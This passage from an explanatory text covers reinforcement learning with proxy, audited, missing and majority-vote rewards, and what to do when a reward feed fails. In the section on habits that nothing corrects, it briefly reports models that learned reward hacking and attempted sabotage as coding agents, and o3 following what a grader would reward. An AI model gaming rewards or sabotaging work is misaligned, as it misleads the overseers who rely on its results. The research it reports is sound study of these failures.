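Here g is the predicted outcome, Y is the true outcome, ρ is the probability of a check, and V is 1 if the check happens and 0 if it doesn't. As in inverse propensity scoring, dividing by ρ makes each checked case also represent the many unchecked ones.

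Suppose the check rate is 5% and the proxy predicts 0.9 for an answer that is actually worth 0. The answer's reward is 0.9 if nobody checks it and 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1 if somebody does. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, which is the correct value. The penalty is large because it has to cancel the undeserved rewards from, on average, 19 unchecked answers.

The average is correct however bad the prediction is, provided that chance alone decides which answers receive a check. A poor prediction does make the individual rewards much noisier. Their variance is (1/ρ − 1) × (Y − g)², which gives these figures for an answer worth 0:

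| Prediction | Check rate | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.9 | −17.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.9 | −3.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.4 |

A developer can therefore reduce the noise by checking more often or by improving the predictions. Checking more often where the prediction is likely to be wrong also helps, as long as the formula uses each answer's actual probability of being checked.

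A more obvious approach is to use the true outcome for checked answers and the proxy for the rest. In the example, a worthless answer would then receive an average reward of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, nearly as much as it would without any checks.

### A test on arithmetic

Wang compared these rewards by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic problems. Each problem came with a "classmate's" suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy came from a reward model trained on 4,096 checked answers, and the other half was a bonus for giving the suggested answer. Copying the classmate therefore always scored at least 0.5 on the proxy, the most any other answer could score.

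The table shows the results on new problems at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Each run used 25,600 answers, and the check rate was 5% unless the table lists a different rate.

| Reward used in training | Checks | Accuracy | Answers that match the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, with a KL penalty ten times as strong | 0 | 79.8% | 42.2% |
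| True outcome if checked, otherwise the proxy | 1,242 | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Checked answers only, divided by the check rate | 1,288 | 97.5% | 31.7% |
| Doubly robust, with the proxy as the prediction | 1,263 | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| Doubly robust, with a recalibrated proxy and targeted checks | 1,288 | 98.1% | 31.4% |
| True outcome for every answer | 25,600 | 98.2% | 31.5% |

With the proxy alone, accuracy peaked at an average of 82% and then fell to 32%, as the model learned to copy almost every suggestion. In two of the three runs, the peak came before any training. The stronger KL penalty slowed the decline without stopping it. With 5% of answers checked and the rewards weighted correctly, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when a program checked every answer. (A match rate of about 31% is what an accurate model should have, since the suggestion is right 30% of the time.)

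Correct weighting prevented the copying even without any prediction (fourth row of the table). Good predictions mainly made learning faster. Averaged over all of training, accuracy was 90.1% with checked answers only, 94.9% with the best doubly robust version and 96.7% with full checking.

The 5% rate leaves out the 4,096 checked answers used to build the reward model. Counting them, the best doubly robust version used 5,384 checks, 21% of the number needed to check every answer. Learning only from checked answers at a 20% rate took a similar number of checks, 5,060, and gave 93.6% accuracy over the whole of training. For a similar number of checks, the predictions still helped, but by much less than they seem to when only the 5% rate is considered. In a longer run, the initial 4,096 checks would be a smaller share of the total.

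This is a small and favourable test. Wang built the flaw into the proxy by hand, used a model with half a billion parameters, and had an exact checker for problems with one short answer. Three runs per method are enough to distinguish 98% from 32%, but not to rank the methods that reached about 97%. The rare, very large corrections could cause more trouble in long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and a developer can run far fewer than 25,600.

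### Paying for clues along the way

An agent may still learn very little from a verified outcome if success depends on several hidden facts at once. Suppose the robot can no longer inspect the switches before it chooses a door, and instead hears an early report on each one that is right 80% of the time. One report alone gives no information about which door is safe, so the robot has to remember both and combine them. Doing so gives the correct answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

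Wang measures the strength of the evidence by correlation. If the robot buys an audit of one switch after the task, the result correlates at 0.6 with that switch's report. The verified outcome correlates at 0.6² = 0.36 with the right combination of two reports, and at 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 with four switches. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the correlation, so learning from outcomes with four switches takes about 21 times as many examples as learning from audits. In practice it takes even more, because the robot also has to find the right combination among many.

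In simulations with 32 reports, four of which mattered, an agent that bought only verified outcomes needed a median of 21,176 attempts to identify the best policy with confidence, compared with 598 for an agent that bought audits. Wang priced an audit at a tenth of a verification, and learning from outcomes cost 87 times as much in total as learning from audits.

Neural-network agents showed a similar gap. Wang compared agents with the same evidence budget on four memory tasks with two or three hidden facts. The agent that combined audits with occasional verification ended within 0.07 of the best possible score. Agents that used their whole budget on verified outcomes ended 0.25 to 0.32 below it, no better than if they had remembered nothing. An agent that verified every attempt, using about five to six times the budget, did no better. With a small language model as the policy, the audited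 version solved 8 of 10 problems with two hidden facts, and the version trained on outcomes alone solved 2.

When the agent also had to walk around a grid to find the clues, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The tasks Wang chose are also unusually hard to learn from outcomes, because a clue is useless until the agent combines it with all the others. If each clue improves the chance of success a little on its own, an agent can learn from outcomes one clue at a time, and audits should help much less.

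## What agents do when no outside reward arrives

An agent that requests audits still gets some outside evidence. When that evidence stops completely, the effect depends on what the software records in its place. If clicks had stopped arriving, the *Le Soleil* headline agent would have kept using its last model indefinitely. Other systems record a number when a reward is missing, and the agent learns from that number.

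### Silence recorded as zero

Suppose an agent correctly expects a reward of 10 from action A and 8 from action B. It always takes the action with the higher estimate, and it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. Then the reward feed fails, and the software enters 0 for every missing reward. Each try of A now lowers its estimate by 10%:

10 → 9 → 8.1 → 7.29

After the third try the agent switches to B, although nothing in the world has changed. One try of B lowers its estimate for B to 7.2, and the agent goes back to A. If the outage continues, both estimates keep falling. After 30 zero rewards, the agent prefers a third action that it correctly values at 2.

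Repairing the feed may not return the agent to A. If rewards return just after the first switch, the agent takes B and receives 8, which matches its estimate for B. Its estimate for A stays at 7.29 because the agent updates only the action it takes. It never tries A again and receives 2 less at every step than A would give. An agent that acts at random on 10% of steps would try A on about 5% of all steps. It would need three tries to raise its estimate for A above 8, which would take about 60 steps on average.

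Zero can also be a high score. The cooling-plant agents described earlier received the negative of the energy they used as their reward, so 0 would have been the best possible result. If a meter outage were recorded as 0, the agent would favour whatever it happened to do while the meter was down.

If a verifier crashes and gives every answer 0, GRPO makes no update, because the rewards in each group are equal. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning then stalls. A KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still pulls the policy towards its reference model. A partial failure can do more harm than a total one. If four answers are all correct but the system loses one score and records it as 0, three of them get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73.

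### Habits that nothing corrects

False zeros can't change a frozen policy, but the policy also keeps any mistaken habit it learned in training. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

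During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level, so no update could favour one over the other. The difference appears only after the coin moves, when the policy is no longer learning. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because the two behaviours then earned different rewards.

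Large language models show related failures. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat and also attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but the bad behaviour persisted in agent tasks. As with the coin, the safety training had covered only situations where a narrower habit was good enough. In the 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, o3 increasingly followed what it believed a grader would reward, which suggests another such habit. After release there may be no grader, and nobody has established what a model with that habit does then.

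A model with fixed weights can also pick up habits from its context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) let a 9-billion-parameter model read its own earlier attempts, with their results, before each new task. Its success rate across four environments rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, but it often skipped inspecting the new task and checking its work. Also updating the weights from live reward, using GRPO, restored some of the checking and raised success slightly, to 51.6%.

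### Letting the model vote on its own answers

A developer who has questions without reference answers can let the model produce its own reward. The most common *pseudo-reward* of this kind is a majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model trains on the same questions it has to answer. It writes perhaps 64 answers to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

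*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the MATH-500 problems from 64.0% to 85.0% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 40.8% to 51.0%, without giving either model any correct answers.

When the most frequent answer is wrong, however, it receives a reward of 1 and right answers receive 0. J is then negative for that question, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that each update would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) if it ran to its optimum under a KL penalty of strength β.

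Suppose β = 1 and a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes, while the right one has 30%. After one such update, the wrong answer has 64%. After three, it has 93% and the right answer has 3.5%. Real updates shift the votes less than this, but each one still increases the wrong answer's share.

Collecting more votes helps only if the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by chance in sampling from errors that arise because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five votes is correct 68% of the time, and the majority of 65 votes is correct about 95% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of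 the time, going from five votes to 65 lowers the chance of a correct label from 32% to about 5%.

### Where the gains come from

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three models did on individual problems from two benchmarks during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mainly made them do so more consistently. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse at 21.6%.

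Results varied widely around that average. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which reliably solved most of the problems from the start. Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because its gains on other problems outweighed the losses, so an operator who watched only that score would have missed them.

These figures suggest that voting only sharpens what a model already prefers, but in other experiments, learning also carried over between problems. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the model's answers had converged on the majority answers, none of which were correct. Yet its scores improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

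*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on wrong majority answers can still make right answers more likely. Each update to the model's shared weights combines the gradients from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the gradients from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

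In one experiment, whether reward errors had something in common mattered far more than how many there were. The experiment corrupted the true rewards in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the correct one, using a score of 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

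Even so, training with true labels gave a better final model. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

### Full agreement on wrong answers

Longer training usually ends in collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on majority votes at first performed as well as one trained on true answers. Later, its agreement with the majority kept rising while its accuracy fell. They adjusted four important training settings and combined the most stable choices, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. For another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reward's accuracy had dropped almost to zero by step 200.

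In the extreme case, the model gives one answer to everything. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions under majority voting, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. In the paper's main comparison, only models with extra mathematical pretraining gained from majority voting.

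Rewarding confidence instead of agreement fails in other ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the model for the probability it assigned to its whole answer, its answers became too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per token, the model padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

Surprisingly, the model of He and colleagues stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. Each problem has its own adjustable number, and all the problems share another, which might represent a general tendency to answer 0.

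With N problems, each private number gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared number gets a contribution from all of them. At first the contributions cancel, because different problems favour different answers. Chance then tips the shared number slightly one way. Problems that are still undecided respond by pushing it further, until their own preferences reach about 79% for one answer. With more problems, each takes longer to get there, so the shared tendency has more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

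N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G shrinks to zero as the initial preferences approach 79%. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a model that starts with preferences of 62% collapses at about 900 problems, and one that starts at 73% at about 8,000. (These values of δ and λ are only for illustration.)

In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because predictions from the network's initial state underestimated collapse and were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

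Ding's account seems compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors over nine early steps shared a small component, far weaker than the true signal's but larger than chance would produce. Such a shared error could be harmless at step 20 and still grow large enough to dominate by step 1,000.

### Repairs to the vote

Most repairs change which answer wins the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program, run it and compare the result with the stated answer. Confirmed answers get extra votes. If six solutions give 12 and four give 15, but the programs confirm three of the 15s and each confirmed answer counts as three votes, 15 wins by ten votes to six.

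*CoRE* (2026) weights agreement by the model's confidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the vote among different models, which are less likely to make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues have the model rephrase each question and also train it on agreement across the wordings.

Lin and colleagues track how often the answer with the most votes on a problem changes from one step to the next, which requires no true labels. While the leading answer keeps changing, they reduce its reward and give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the leading answer later stops changing, they skip many of the problem's updates, in case it is wrong. This cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

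| Repair | Test | Plain majority vote | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs check the answers (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Confidence weighting (*CoRE*) | Average gain, 42 pairs of model and benchmark | +20.4 points | +21.7 points |
| Vote among different models (*LLMs as a Jury*) | Gain of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 | +1.5 points | +4.5 points |
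| The same | Gain of a 7-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 | +9.0 points | +8.5 points |
| Rephrased questions (Bai and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| Watching for changes of winner (Lin and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, four benchmarks | 24.1% | 29.2% |

Confidence weighting therefore added only 1.3 points to the average gain of plain voting, but it reached the same accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer training steps. The other rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. The program checks also use outside evidence, which may be why they helped most on hard problems, where the majority is wrong more often.

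Chen and colleagues reward the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms it. If the check is inconclusive, they penalize the majority answer and give higher rewards to the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose eight solutions give the answers A, A, A, A, B, B, C and D, and the penalty setting is 1. Each A then gets −0.25, each B +0.33, and C and D +0.17 each. The rewards differ, so GRPO keeps learning. However, the rule also penalizes a correct majority answer if the proof search fails and leaves the check inconclusive.

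Stopping early is simpler, but the right moment varies. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while the most stable run lasted 1,000 steps. They propose using the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% to forecast, with little compute, how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. Finding that step requires the true answers, because they define reward accuracy as a comparison with the true reward, although they say the method needs none. A developer without true answers could limit training to a small set of problems, or watch how often the winning answers change.

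Obtaining a few true labels is another option. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), an idealized strategy for choosing which labels to obtain substantially reduced collapse.

### Learning that needs no task reward

An agent can also learn from facts that don't depend on its own judgment, such as the next word in a document. In RLP, a method described by He and colleagues, a model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next piece of text and receives a reward if the reasoning improves the prediction. If the correct word had a probability of 20% without the reasoning and 50% with it, the reward might be ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The model gets no reward for agreeing with itself, because its prediction is compared with text that already exists.

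Robots can learn skills in a similar way. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot a randomly chosen skill number at the start of each attempt. A second network tried to guess the number from the robot's states, and the robot earned more when the guess was confident and right:

reward = ln(probability given to the correct number) − ln(probability by chance)

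The agent is rewarded when a classifier can tell which skill it is using from the states it visits. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2 when the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 90%, and 0 when it does no better than chance. The agent therefore has to move differently for each skill, and simulated bodies trained this way learned to walk and jump without any reward for walking or jumping.

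An agent cannot learn from any of this which results people want. A household robot may predict perfectly that a dropped plate will break, and may even have a distinct skill for dropping plates, but someone must still supply a goal before it can use that knowledge well. Meinert and colleagues therefore ask that a lifelong learner acquire reusable knowledge before any reward makes it valuable, and transfer that knowledge quickly once a reward arrives.

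### When the reward feed fails

A deployed system first has to notice that rewards have stopped. If 5% of visits normally bring a click, there is less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of seeing 200 visits in a row without one, so a busy site can raise an alarm almost immediately. Detection takes longer when rewards are rare. Meta's users gave hearts to 0.1% of replies, so the same confidence would take more than 10,000 replies without a heart.

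Partial losses are harder to detect. If a fault deletes a fifth of the clicks, the click rate falls from 5% to 4%, and it takes about 3,500 visits to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. The drop could also occur because readers have lost interest. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by sending artificial clicks through the same path, under event keys that the learner ignores, and checking that they arrive.

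The log should have a separate marker for "no measurement". Without one, a service that handles a thousand requests a second and enters 0 whenever a join window closes would record 60,000 false zeros a minute. Once the alarm goes off, operators can pause the learner and keep logging contexts, actions and propensities. If the clicks are still in a queue, the system can match them to those records later. If they are permanently lost, random exploration reduces clicks without producing any evidence, so operators may as well switch it off.

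Pausing training prevents further damage but doesn't undo damage done before the alarm. Suppose the feed fails at 14:00, the alarm goes off at 14:20 and the join window is ten minutes. Models saved by 14:00 are safe to restore, but later ones may have learned from false zeros. The bad data starts at 13:50, because decisions made after that had less than their full ten minutes to receive a reward before the feed failed. Operators should repair or exclude the records from 13:50 onward before training resumes.

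Learning from a pseudo-reward while the true reward is missing is risky, because operators who can't measure true results also can't see when the pseudo-reward starts to mislead the agent. The last good policy goes out of date, so a long outage may call for a simpler fallback. MSN's news policies lost more than half their clicks within two days, so a news site might return to its editors' ordering. A cooling plant can return control to its existing controller, which ran on alternate days in the 2022 trials, so operators had a recent record of its performance.
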